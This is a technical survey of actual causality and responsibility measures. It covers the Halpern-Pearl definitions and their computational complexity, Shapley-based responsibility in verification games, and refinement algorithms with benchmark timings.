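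Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls a set of variables X with values x an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

1. X really had the values x, and φ really occurred.
2. There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of variables, such that φ does not occur if X has the values x′ and the variables in W keep their actual values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

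If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. The set W matters in a standard example where Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The variables ST and BT record who throws, SH and BH whose stone hits the intact bottle, and BS whether the bottle shatters:

SH = ST, BH = BT ∧ ¬SH, BS = SH ∨ BH

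| Variable | What happened | Suzy does not throw | Suzy does not throw, BH stays 0 | Billy does not throw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SH | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BH | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| BS | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suzy's throw fails the but-for test because Billy's stone would have hit the bottle if she had not thrown. But Billy's stone did not hit it, so the second condition allows BH to be held at 0. With BH at 0, the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause because, for every choice of W, Suzy's stone still hits the bottle if he does not throw.

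The result depends on which variables the modeller includes. Without SH and BH, the model treats the two children alike, and the only cause involving the throws is both throws together.

### Where the quantifiers come from

The original definition allows the variables in W to take values they never had, so Suzy's throw can be shown to be a cause by supposing that Billy did not throw. Supposing that Suzy did not throw would make Billy's throw a cause in the same way, so the definition also requires that the outcome still occur when X keeps its actual value, W has its hypothetical values and any subset of the remaining variables returns to its actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because the bottle does not break if Billy throws, Suzy does not, and BH returns to its actual value of 0.

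An algorithm therefore has to find an imagined change that passes a test for all subsets, a question of the form ∃∀. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) reports that Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved the problem Σ₂-complete in general and NP-complete if every variable has only two values. The test over subsets is redundant in two-valued models. A cause under this definition is always a single variable, so the algorithm doesn't have to check minimality.

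An example by Mark Hopkins and Pearl prompted the 2005 revision. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B does not shoot, and C does. Under the original definition, A's loading is a cause of the death because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C had not. The revised definition also requires that, with the gun loaded, the prisoner still die if only part of this change is made. If C holds fire and B still does not shoot, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is no longer a cause.

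This extra test keeps the problem in the form ∃∀ even in two-valued models. Causes can now also contain several variables, so the algorithm has to check that no smaller set is a cause, and this check has the form ∀∃. The class D₂ contains problems that combine a Σ₂ question with a Π₂ question in this way.

Halpern's 2015 version needs no safeguard, because the variables in W keep their actual values. Checking the second condition then requires only a search for W and x′ and a quick calculation, so it is in NP. Minimality requires that a similar search find nothing for any smaller set. Together, these conditions put the problem in D^P, the class of problems that combine an NP question with the negation of another, such as whether the largest group of mutual acquaintances in a network has exactly k members.

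| Version | Is this single variable a cause? | Is this set of variables a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2001 | NP-complete with two values, Σ₂-complete in general | same, as every cause is a single variable |
| Updated, 2005 | Σ₂-complete | D₂-complete, according to Aleksandrowicz and colleagues |
| Modified, 2015 | NP-complete | D^P-complete |

Halpern's proof of NP-hardness shows why choosing W is difficult. In the proof, each variable of a Boolean formula φ copies a master switch, which is off. A lamp lights if the switch is on and φ is true. To test whether the lamp is dark because the switch is off, the algorithm turns the switch on and chooses a set W of variables to hold at false. The other variables become true. Each choice of W therefore gives a truth assignment, and the switch being off is a cause exactly when φ is satisfiable.

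The proofs for sets of variables have a gap. Both papers show that the second and third conditions are hard separately and then combine the results. But this produces two causal models, one for each condition, whereas the question is about a single model.

For the modified definition, a small extension of Halpern's construction shows that deciding whether a pair of variables is a cause is D^P-hard, which matches the upper bound. The construction uses two formulas φ and ψ with no variables in common, whose variables all copy switch A. It adds a second switch B, and both switches are off. The lamp lights if A and B are on and φ is true, or if A is on, B is off and ψ is true. If ψ is satisfiable, switch A alone is a cause of the lamp being off, so the pair of switches is not minimal and therefore not a cause. If ψ is unsatisfiable, the pair is a cause exactly when φ is satisfiable. Deciding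 whether the pair is a cause therefore means deciding whether φ is satisfiable and ψ is not, which is the standard D^P-complete problem.

For the updated definition, the 2014 proof establishes membership in D₂ and Σ₂-hardness, but not D₂-hardness.

### Degrees of responsibility

Under the original and updated definitions, every voter for the winner is a cause of the victory, whether the vote is 11–0 or 6–5. To separate the two cases, Hana Chockler and Halpern introduced a degree of responsibility in 2004. A cause has degree 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. At 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. At 11–0, five other voters would have to switch first, so k = 5 and the degree is 1/6.

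Under the original definition, this also removes the void when both factories dump 20 kg. If one factory had held back, the other's choice would have been decisive, so each has degree 1/2.

The imagined changes can also, oddly, make one agent's responsibility depend on an option that another agent never used. In a variant Halpern discusses, company A dumps 100 kg, company B dumps 60 kg, and 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only A is a cause. Under the original and updated definitions, B is also a cause if A could have dumped, say, 50 kg, but not if A's only options were 0 and 100 kg.

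An algorithm can find the degree of responsibility by binary search, asking an oracle whether the degree is at least 1/2, 1/4 and so on. With 1,000 possible values, it needs about ten questions. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues report that under the original definition, these are NP questions in two-valued models and Σ₂ questions in general. Under the updated definition, they are Σ₂ questions for single variables and D₂ questions for sets. In each case, computing the degree is complete for the class of functions computable in polynomial time with logarithmically many such questions.

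Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent believed beforehand. In the firing squad example, the marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the other nine have responsibility 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. The algorithm for computing blame can make all its oracle queries at once, because no query depends on an earlier answer.

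### Compact models and solvers

The equations of a causal model are already a compact description. In *Model Checking Causality*, De Lima and Lorini (2024) allow any set of propositional formulas instead of only equations, and call this set a causal base. A causal base can leave some outcomes open. For example, it can specify that a conference accepts only good papers without specifying that it accepts all of them.

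In the running example, authors each decide whether to put a lot of time into a joint paper. The paper is readable if at least one does and good if at least two do. A workshop accepts it if it is readable, and a conference accepts it if it is good.

The logic has an operator for what must be true after a change to the base. For example, one author's effort guarantees acceptance at the workshop under the original rules, but if the workshop starts to accept only good papers, guaranteeing acceptance takes two authors' effort. De Lima and Lorini express actual causes by using this operator to model an intervention on a variable, which replaces the variable's equation with a fixed value.

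De Lima and Lorini's model checker translates the base and the formula into a Boolean formula with "there is" and "for all" quantifiers, which is only polynomially longer than the input. An algorithm can evaluate such formulas with polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. This bound is higher than the bounds for a single question about a cause because it covers the whole language, including nested claims about changes. De Lima and Lorini implemented the procedure and measured its running time on an example.

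In *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019), Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner translate the check for causal models with two-valued variables into input for a satisfiability solver. They report that the check takes less than five seconds on models with more than 4,000 variables, which have too many possible sets W for any program to try one by one. NP-hardness therefore did not make the check impractical on these models, though it may on others.

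### Are games cheaper?

Under Halpern's definition, checking whether a named set of variables is a cause has complexity D^P, but the problem is NP-complete for a single named variable. Baier and colleagues present their polynomial-time check for coalitions, and the NP bound for individuals that follows from it, as an advantage over "the harder class" D^P. The bound for individuals should instead be compared with the NP-complete single-variable problem.

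The inputs also differ in size. Baier and colleagues translate a causal model into a game by turning each variable into a player. The players move in the order of the equations, and each sees all earlier choices before choosing a value for its variable. The equations serve as the players' strategies. For n two-valued variables, the game tree has 2ⁿ leaves. For the models that Ibrahim and colleagues checked in seconds, it would have more than 10¹²⁰⁰ leaves. As with the one-line description of 40 factories, a time bound that is polynomial in the size of the tree is exponential in the size of the causal model.

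Without this expansion, even the but-for test can be hard. Suppose a named set contains n independent switches, all off, and the outcome is that a formula φ over the switches is false. Some other setting of the switches prevents the outcome exactly when φ is satisfiable. The test is easy for a single two-valued variable, because an algorithm can flip its value and recompute the equations without using the game.

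Finally, the two approaches check different properties. Baier and colleagues prove that causal responsibility in the translated game corresponds exactly to but-for causes, the case where W is empty. Their notion therefore does not single out Suzy. They defend this by replacing the children with two assassins who, unaware of each other, shoot at the same person. Most people would hold both responsible, whichever bullet arrived first. They also object that Halpern's test holds fixed the fact that Billy's stone missed, which nobody decided.

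Holding facts fixed can also give strange results. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote into a man's coffee, and an assassin, seeing this, adds poison only because the antidote will neutralise it. The man survives. If the test keeps the poison fixed and removes the antidote, he dies, so the antidote is a cause of his survival under all three versions, even though there would have been no poison without it. The game gives the more intuitive answer, since it keeps the assassin's strategy fixed instead of the action. Halpern accepts that this is a problem and proposes excluding scenarios that are less normal than what happened.

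Games can represent who knew what, which the equations do not. For example, the equations for the bottle do not show whether Billy knew that Suzy had thrown. This is a better reason to use games than their computational complexity, unless the game is already available as a tree.

### Explaining verification results

Hardware and software engineers use actual causes to interpret a model checker's output. When a system violates its specification, the checker returns a counterexample, a run that shows the violation. The run can be long, and most of it may be unrelated to the error. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* describes a common approach that looks for minimal sets of values whose change would remove the violation. A value's degree of responsibility is 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest such set that contains it.

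Suppose every request must receive an answer at the next step, and a run of 100 steps with 20 signals contains unanswered requests at steps 1 and 5. To repair the run, one must remove the request at step 1 or add an answer at step 2, and also remove the request at step 5 or add an answer at step 6. Each of these four signal values has degree of responsibility 1/2. The other 1,996 have degree 0, so a tool could highlight only the four.

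The same idea applies when the specification holds. A coverage check identifies the parts of a design that the specification depends on, usually by changing one part at a time. If two redundant sensors can each trigger an alarm, changing either one alone makes no difference, so the check would report that neither matters. Each sensor has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, however, because changing both would break the specification.

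The choice of definition also matters in practice. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues cite work on program verification in which the updated definition gave more intuitive results than the original for finding the code that caused a violation.

A cause may be a pattern over time, such as a signal that stays on too long, so single values are not always a good explanation. In *Checking and Sketching Causes on Temporal Sequences*, Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues present CATS as the first tool that automatically checks whether a given temporal property of a system's inputs caused an observed effect. CATS can also search for causes by trying candidates exhaustively.

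The degree depends only on the smallest set, so it ignores how many sets a value belongs to. A state that makes the difference in a single combination with two others gets 1/3, while one that does so in hundreds of combinations with three others gets only 1/4. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* gives this as a reason to use the Shapley value instead, which accounts for all the combinations.

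## How is a degree of responsibility computed with the Shapley value?

Dividing responsibility requires some kind of averaging, as the crash in the warehouse corridor shows. No single agent could have prevented that crash, but any two of the three could have. The simplest measure, which Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) call the counterfactual value in *Dimensions of Power*, depends on whether the outcome would still have been preventable without a given agent's help. It is 0 for the dispatcher and for each robot, because the other two could have prevented the crash without them. The Shapley value instead averages over every coalition that an agent might join, and it gives each of the three a share of 1/3.

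### Switching pairs

Let v(C) be 1 if coalition C can prevent the outcome and 0 if it cannot. A switching pair (C, i) consists of a coalition C that cannot prevent the outcome and an agent i whose joining makes it able to, so v(C) = 0 and v(C ∪ {i}) = 1. With n agents, the Shapley value of agent i is

Shap(i) = the sum of |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! over all switching pairs (C, i).

Suppose the agents join a coalition one at a time in random order. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of C have joined when i arrives, since the members of C can arrive in |C|! orders, the agents after i in (n − |C| − 1)! orders, and all n agents in n! orders. The Shapley value is therefore the probability that i is the agent whose arrival gives the coalition the power to prevent the outcome. In the corridor, robot 1 belongs to two switching pairs, one with the dispatcher and one with robot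 2. Each has weight 1!·1!/3! = 1/6, so robot 1's Shapley value is 1/3.

Baier and colleagues apply the formula to an example with three prison guards. A prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires a gun that is already loaded. Guard 2 does not know whether guard 1 loaded the gun, but guard 3 knows what both did. The figures below assume that guard 3 has a separate gun, because with a shared gun, guard 1 could save the prisoner alone by not loading it. The minimal coalitions that can prevent the death are then {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

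| Order of joining | Guard who makes the difference |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 |

Guard 3 therefore has a forward responsibility of 2/3, and guards 1 and 2 have 1/6 each.

The shares change when explaining a particular run. Suppose guard 1 loads the gun, guard 2 does not fire and guard 3 does. Guard 3 knew that the prisoner's life now depended on guard 3 alone, so guard 3 bears all the strategic backward responsibility. Causal responsibility also depends on what guard 3 would have done in other circumstances. If guard 3 would have fired anyway, guard 3 again has the whole share. But if guard 3 would have held fire had guard 1 not loaded the gun, guards 1 and 3 have 1/2 each.

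Exactly one guard makes the difference in each row of the table, so the shares add up to 1. They also add up to 1 in any game where all agents together could prevent the outcome and at least one agent must cooperate to prevent it. At least one agent in such a game therefore has a positive share, even when no agent is individually responsible. For example, when each factory holds 20 kg and both act at once, each has a forward responsibility of 1/2.

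An agent has a positive share exactly when it belongs to some responsible coalition. Baier and colleagues intend the size of the share only for comparing agents within one game, not across runs, models or types of responsibility. For example, each marksman in the firing squad has a share of 1/10 and a factory has 1/2 because the squad has more members, but this does not mean that a marksman is less responsible than a factory. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* suggests that the number may have no meaning of its own but can rank events by their causal relevance.

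### From agents to states

A program under test often has no named agents, only states where it can continue in more than one way. In *Responsibility and verification*, Mascle, Baier and colleagues (2021) treat each state as a player that picks the next state. For each set C of states, they define a game in which player Sat makes the choices in C and tries to satisfy the specification, while player Unsat makes all other choices and tries to violate it. The value v(C) is 1 if Sat has a winning strategy, and they call the Shapley value of a state its importance. This is a forward notion of responsibility because it applies before any run has failed.

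One example is a system that keeps testing a server. The server can answer correctly or fail. After a correct answer, the system enters the state "ok", where it may wait or start another test. The specification requires infinitely many tests and only finitely many failures. Sat needs control of both the server and "ok" to meet the specification, so each has importance 1/2.

The second version adds a backup server, and the state "check" chooses which server to test. Sat now needs "ok" and any two of "check" and the two servers. If both servers answer correctly, it does not matter which one the system tests, and if only one does, "check" must always choose that one. "Ok" keeps its importance of 1/2, but each of the other three has 1/6, so the original server is less critical than it was without the backup.

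Importance is the same for a specification and its negation. One side always has a winning strategy in these games, so a set of states can guarantee the specification exactly when the remaining states cannot guarantee its violation. Each switching pair for the specification therefore corresponds to one of equal weight for its negation. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* notes that this symmetry does not hold for backward responsibility, because a run that violates a specification is not a counterexample to its negation.

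### Engraving a failing run

When a model checker finds a failing run, an engineer wants to know which choices mattered. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* (Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues, 2024) answers this with a construction called engraving. To test a set C of states, an algorithm deletes every exit from the run's other states except the one the run took. These other states then behave as they did on the run, while the states in C can choose again.

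The run does not show which transitions would have been taken from the states it never visited. Under the pessimistic reading, Unsat chooses these transitions, so C must succeed whatever Unsat chooses. Under the optimistic reading, Sat chooses them in C's favor.

The paper's example is a railway modelled with five states, three for switches and two for end points. Switch s₁ sends a train to s₂ or s₃, and each of those sends it either to its destination or onto an unfinished line, where it crashes. On the failing run, the train goes from s₁ to s₂ and crashes. The table shows which sets of switches could have prevented the crash.

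| Switches in C | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| s₁ | no | yes |
| s₂ | yes | yes |
| s₃ | no | no |
| s₁, s₂ | yes | yes |
| s₁, s₃ | yes | yes |
| s₂, s₃ | yes | yes |
| all three | yes | yes |

The readings differ only in the row for s₁. That switch could have sent the train to s₃, but what s₃ would have done is unknown.

Under the pessimistic reading, s₂ forms switching pairs with the empty set, {s₁} and {s₃}, so its share is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3. The only other switching pairs are ({s₃}, s₁) and ({s₁}, s₃), which give s₁ and s₃ a share of 1/6 each. Under the optimistic reading, s₁ and s₂ could each have prevented the crash alone, so they have a share of 1/2 each and s₃ has 0. The two end points have a share of 0 under both readings. Without any run, all three switches would have an importance of 1/3, because any two of them can bring the train to its destination.

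The state s₃ has a positive pessimistic share even though the train never reached it. Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues justify this by arguing that s₁ could have avoided the crash only with the help of s₃. Under the pessimistic reading, a switch is never assumed to have received help that it might not have got, which suits systems with unreliable or hostile parts. The optimistic reading assigns responsibility only to states on the failing run. It suits an engineer who can repair the rest of the program and wants to know where a different choice could have avoided the failure. However, it may assign responsibility to a switch whose alternative setting would have led to another crash.

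Engraving also avoids a problem with causal responsibility, which requires a complete strategy for every agent. It needs only the choices that the run reveals, but it must assume that whoever made a choice once would make it again at every visit. This assumption helps in the warehouse where deliveries repeat forever and robot 2 escaped strategic responsibility for driving on. After engraving, the dispatcher always chooses the crossing, as on the run, so braking in the standoff prevents every later crash.

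The construction requires a run that visits states without repetition and then repeats a fixed loop forever, because it cannot represent a run that leaves the same state in two different ways. Any system that can violate one of the objectives in the next table has a failing run of this form.

### What the shares cost to compute

The railway has a safety objective, which means never entering a bad state. A reachability objective means entering a good state at least once. A Büchi objective means visiting a given set of states infinitely often, as when a server must keep returning to "ready". For a parity objective, each state has a number, and the highest number that occurs infinitely often in a run must be even. Büchi objectives are a special case of parity objectives, with 2 for states in the set and 1 for all others.

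For each objective, the table lists the problems of deciding whether a state's share is positive and computing how large it is. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* collects these results and proves most of the backward ones, except those for safety. Forward importance and pessimistic responsibility have the same complexity.

| Objective | Forward or pessimistic: positive? | Forward or pessimistic: value | Optimistic: positive? | Optimistic: value |
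|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | NP-complete | #P-complete | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Reachability | NP-complete | #P-complete | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Büchi | NP-complete | #P-complete | polynomial time | in #P |
| Parity | NP-complete | #P-complete | in NP | in #P |

The pessimistic problem is in NP because there is a short proof that a state s has a positive share, namely a set C for which (C, s) is a switching pair. An algorithm checks the proof by solving two games to confirm that Sat loses with C and wins with C and s. For the first three objectives, each game can be solved in polynomial time. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for parity games, so there the proof also contains a winning strategy for each game, which an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

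**Why it is NP-hard.** Mascle and colleagues reduce Boolean satisfiability to the forward problem. They turn a list of clauses into a graph with a goal, in which every state also has an exit to a dead end. Unsat can use that exit wherever it is in control, so Sat can reach the goal only by controlling every state on some path to it. The main path has three parts:

1. For each clause, it passes through one of the clause's entries, such as "not x".
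2. It passes through the state s.
3. For each variable, it passes through either "x is true" or "x is false", and then reaches the goal.

Each entry also has a shortcut that skips s and leads to the variable state that contradicts the entry. For example, the entry "not x" has a shortcut to "x is true".

If some assignment satisfies all the clauses, let C contain the clause states, the entries that the assignment makes true and the variable states that match the assignment. C contains a complete path when s is added but not without it, because the shortcuts from true entries lead to variable states outside C. So (C, s) is a switching pair.

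Conversely, suppose that (C, s) is a switching pair. The path through s picks an entry for every clause and a value for every variable. If one of those values contradicted one of the entries, the shortcut between them would give C a path without s, and (C, s) would not be a switching pair. The values therefore satisfy every clause. So s has positive importance exactly when the list of clauses is satisfiable.

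*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* transfers the result to pessimistic backward responsibility by adding a new starting state with two exits, one to the old starting state and one to a dead end. The failing run goes straight to the dead end. Any successful set must contain the new state and use the exit to the old starting state, after which the game is the same as before. Engraving does not change the old part of the graph, because the failing run never enters it.

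For a reachability objective, the optimistic reading is easier to compute because a set of states can reach the goal only if one of its members could do so alone. Suppose that a set can reach the goal with the help of all other states, and consider the last state from that set on the successful path. After that state, the path cannot return to the failing run, whose engraved choices would carry it to failure. The failing run leads to that state anyway, so the state could have reached the goal alone. If w states can succeed alone, each has a share of 1/w and all others have 0.

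Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues prove the same for safety. Their algorithm tests each state separately, and each test takes linear time. However, the optimistic value only shows which states are responsible and does not rank them.

Büchi objectives do not follow this pattern. Suppose a robot must visit its charger infinitely often. On the failing run, it leaves home, passes a junction and gets stuck in a ditch. At home it could have taken a road past the charger to the junction, and at the junction it could have turned back home. Changing only the choice at home gives one visit to the charger before the ditch. Changing only the choice at the junction gives an endless loop without the charger. Changing both gives an endless loop past the charger, so both choices are responsible although neither change is enough alone.

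*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* proves that in every minimal successful set with more than one state, exactly one state jumps forward along the failing run by way of a required state, and the others jump back. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a state has any responsibility by searching for this pattern. Computing the Shapley value requires counting all such sets, and there may be exponentially many. For parity objectives, the algorithm no longer works because a successful loop may need several forward jumps to avoid states with high odd numbers. It is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for that case.

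The #P results depend on what the algorithm counts. Mascle and colleagues count the orders in which a state changes the outcome, and dividing this count by n! gives the Shapley value. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* counts all switching pairs together, but the Shapley value requires the number of pairs of each size.

An engineer may only want to know whether a state's share exceeds some limit, such as 1/4. For the pessimistic reading, Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues show that deciding this is NP-hard and in PSPACE, but leave the exact complexity open. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2008) narrows this range by proving that it is PP-complete to decide whether a voter has more power in one weighted voting system than in another. PP is the class of problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of all possible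 guesses are correct.

The membership proof works for any two quantities that count correct guesses, so it also places the question about a limit in PP. This question is still not easy, because an algorithm could find the exact share by answering it for a polynomial number of different limits.

Importance is harder to compute for more expressive specifications. A Rabin objective is a list of pairs of conditions, each requiring that some states recur forever and others eventually stop appearing, and the run must satisfy at least one pair. Solving a game with such an objective is already NP-complete, and Mascle and colleagues show that deciding whether a state has positive importance is Σ₂-complete. For specifications in full linear temporal logic, solving one game is 2EXPTIME-complete, and so are deciding whether a state's importance is positive and deciding whether it exceeds a given threshold.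 Trying all sets of states adds only an exponential factor, so these problems stay in 2EXPTIME.

### Other ways to weigh the pairs

The Banzhaf index uses the same switching pairs but gives them all the weight 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra explain the difference in terms of probability. For the Shapley value, agents join in a random order, whereas for the Banzhaf index, a coin toss decides whether each of the other agents is in the coalition. With eight agents, a pair has a Shapley weight of 1/8 if its coalition is empty and 1/280 if its coalition has three agents. Its Banzhaf weight is 1/128 in both cases.

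Another measure, the 1/(k+1) rule from the literature on actual causes, uses only an agent's smallest switching pair. In the example with two servers, each state belongs to a switching pair with two other states, so "ok", "check" and both servers all receive 1/3, even though the system cannot work without "ok".

The three measures can also rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose a plant can be shut down either by its engineer and both its technicians, or by its supervisor and at least five of its seven operators. The outcome to prevent is that the plant keeps running.

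| Measure | Engineer | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.136 | 0.178 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.222 | 0.198 |
| Smallest switching pair | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The Shapley value ranks the supervisor first, while the other two measures rank the engineer first. In a random order, at least five of the seven operators arrive before the supervisor with probability 3/8, and both technicians arrive before the engineer with probability 1/3. If coin tosses decide who is in the coalition, it includes at least five operators with probability 0.23 and both technicians with probability 0.25. The final values are lower because the other team can sometimes already shut down the plant, but this lowers both agents' values by the same amount. The choice of measure therefore matters even if shares of responsibility are useful only for ranking agents.

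The Banzhaf index suits cases where there is no reason to think that coalitions form step by step. Its values do not generally add up to 1, which is a disadvantage when the aim is to divide responsibility. In the example with two servers, they add up to 5/4. In the firing squad of ten, each marksman has a Banzhaf value of 1/512, so the total is about 0.02.

The smallest-pair measure has the advantage of being easy to explain, since it depends only on how many others would have had to cooperate.

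The usual defence of the Shapley value is the economist Lloyd Shapley's proof that it is the only measure that divides the whole value among the agents, treats interchangeable agents equally, gives nothing to agents who never make a difference, and is additive. Additivity means that an agent's share in a combined game is the sum of its shares in the separate games. Mu and Najib interpret several such properties as requirements for responsibility. For example, an agent who contributes nothing to an outcome should have a degree of 0. Additivity is harder to interpret when a coalition has value 1 if it can prevent an outcome and 0 if it cannot, because adding two such games can give a coalition the value 2.

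Mu and Najib also expect an agent's responsibility to grow, under certain conditions, when the outcome becomes broader, but this does not always happen. If both factories dump their 20 kg, B's share is 1 for the outcome "B dumps". For the broader outcome "at least one factory dumps", B's share is only 1/2, and A has the other half. An operator could therefore appear less responsible because an investigator described the accident more broadly.

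The shares also depend on what counts as one agent. If B consists of two departments, each with its own 20 kg tank, the fish survive only if A and both departments hold back. Each of the three then gets 1/3, so B's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the factory has no more power than before. Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different groupings, because a new grouping defines a new game. They describe the Owen value, which divides the total first between groups and then within each group. It gives A 1/2 and each of B's departments 1/4. Someone still has to decide which agents belong together.

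## Do Shapley-based computations scale to realistic models?

Computing exact Shapley values requires solving a game for every set of states, which means about a billion games for 30 states. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* puts the practical limit at roughly 30 states, but a model of real software can have millions. The Dresden research group that developed engraving works around this limit by grouping states, ruling out states that cannot matter, or estimating the Shapley values from random samples.

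### Grouping states into actors

In *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems*, one agent can control many states. The modeller supplies a responsibility signature, a triple (A, S_Aux, S_Adv). The auxiliary states in S_Aux always help satisfy the specification, and the adversarial states in S_Adv always work against it. A divides the remaining states into groups called actors, and each actor makes the choices in all of its states.

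For example, suppose seven switches lead into a station, and a train must not reach a platform that is closed for maintenance. Alice controls switches s₀ and s₁, Bob controls s₂ and s₃, and Charlie controls s₄, s₅ and s₆. Alice can send the train to the open platform by herself. Bob and Charlie can do so only together, with Bob passing the train on to s₄ and Charlie sending it to the platform from there. If the three join a coalition in random order, the coalition first becomes able to send the train to the open platform when Alice joins, unless she comes last, so her forward responsibility is 2/3. Bob and Charlie get 1/6 each. The algorithm has to check only eight coalitions of people instead of 128 sets of switches.

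For safety properties, the running time is exponential in the number of actors but only linear in the size of the transition system. In tests on artificial models, it grew exponentially with the number of actors when the model had 100,000 states, and linearly between 50,000 and 500,000 states when there were seven actors. At 500,000 states, moving the model between the model checker PRISM and the tool took four minutes, but the current tool builds the model itself.

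The modeller can group states by the value of a variable. In one example, Ada is driving from Malmö to Västerås but doesn't know the way, and Rebeca, who does, is tired. Rebeca groups the states by hour and finds that only 8, 9, 10 and 13 o'clock have positive responsibility for arriving on time, so she can sleep during the other hours.

Grouping by action requires a change to the model, because several actions may be available in one state. In the new model, each action's group decides whether to offer that action, and an auxiliary state decides whether to take it. If no action is taken, an adversarial state picks one. The example is a puzzle box that shows a number, starting at 0. One button adds 2, another multiplies by 6 and adds 1, and a third squares the number. The box opens if the number is 60 after exactly 20 presses. The multiplying button has a share of 0, because it always produces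 an odd number, which no button can make even. The other two buttons each have a share of 1/2.

Grouping by program module needs an extra module, a scheduler, to decide whose turn it is. Each module's share of responsibility depends heavily on how the modeller wrote the program. In a model of the dining philosophers, who compete for forks, the scheduler had all the responsibility for a deadlock, because its choice of a philosopher's next action also determined which fork the philosopher took. When the researchers changed the model so that each philosopher first chose a fork and then took it, half the responsibility moved to the other modules. A similar change to a model of three generals reduced the scheduler's share from 1 to 0.08.

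A poor choice of groups can also attribute responsibility to the wrong part of a model. In a protocol that resends lost parts of a message, the researchers examined a run where every attempt to send the first part failed. When they grouped states by what the sender was doing, "waiting for an acknowledgement" had a responsibility share of 2/3, although the sender has no choice while it waits. When they grouped states by what both the sender and the channel were doing, the responsible groups were all at the start of a transmission in the channel, where the channel can lose a part of the message.

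### Finding the responsible states by refinement

Grouping gives shares only for groups, and a group's share is generally not the sum of its members' shares. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* presents an algorithm that finds the individual states with a positive share, without requiring anyone to choose the groups:

1. Put all states into one block, or into a few.
2. For each block, look for a union C of other blocks that cannot satisfy the specification alone but can with this block's help.
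3. If every block that makes a difference in this way contains a single state, stop. These are exactly the states with a positive share.
4. Otherwise, split one of the larger blocks that make a difference and return to step 2.

A large block that makes no difference can be discarded safely. Suppose a state s in such a block made the difference to some set C of states. Replace every state in C with its whole block. This larger set succeeds together with s's block, because controlling more states never turns success into failure, so it must also succeed without that block. Removing the other blocks that make no difference doesn't change this. When the algorithm stops, the remaining blocks are single states, all of them in C. So C would have succeeded without s, which contradicts the assumption.

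The algorithm's speed depends on how it splits blocks. Suppose C cannot win alone but can win with block B. The algorithm computes the states from which C can win alone and those from which C and B can win together. The states that are only in the second set form Δ. The frontier is the set of states in both B and Δ that have a transition out of Δ. At these states, one move can settle the outcome. The frontier heuristic splits one of them off from B.

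The railway from the previous section, where the train went from s₁ to s₂ and crashed, shows how this works. Under the pessimistic reading, the algorithm might proceed as follows:

| Round | Blocks | Frontier of the block to split | State split off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {s₁, s₂, s₃, end points} | s₂, s₃ | s₂ |
| 2 | {s₂}, {s₁, s₃, end points} | s₁, s₃ | s₃ |
| 3 | {s₂}, {s₃}, {s₁, end points} | s₁ | s₁ |
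| 4 | {s₁}, {s₂}, {s₃}, {end points} | – | stop |

In round 1, s₁ is not on the frontier because it leads only to s₂ and s₃, which are both in Δ. The end points never have to be separated. Since all three switches are responsible, refinement saves little here.

It saves far more in a model called "clouds". A run first passes through a huge loop-free maze and then reaches one critical state. From there it enters either a second maze, where it is certain to reach the goal, or a third, where it is certain to fail. The frontier of the initial block contains only the critical state, so the algorithm finishes after one split, however large the mazes are.

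For safety and reachability objectives, the frontier provably always contains at least one responsible state, although it may also contain states that are not responsible. For Büchi objectives, the frontier can be empty, in which case the algorithm splits off an arbitrary state from Δ.

After identifying the responsible states, the tool computes their exact shares by checking only sets of those states. This works because leaving out a state that never makes a difference does not change the other states' shares. The number of sets to check therefore grows exponentially with the number of responsible states rather than the total number of states.

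### Measured running times

An extended version of the paper tests refinement on nine models. The tool first removes states with only one exit and states from which the outcome is already certain. The remaining states or groups are listed in the table as "candidates". Refinement started from a single block and split off random frontier states. Each time is the average of ten runs on a laptop with 24 GB of memory, with a 60-second limit per run.

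| Model | States | Candidates | Responsible | Without refinement | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| generals | 60 | 38 | 20 | over 60 s | 0.96 s |
| station | 84 | 27 | 24 | 25.9 s | 7.65 s |
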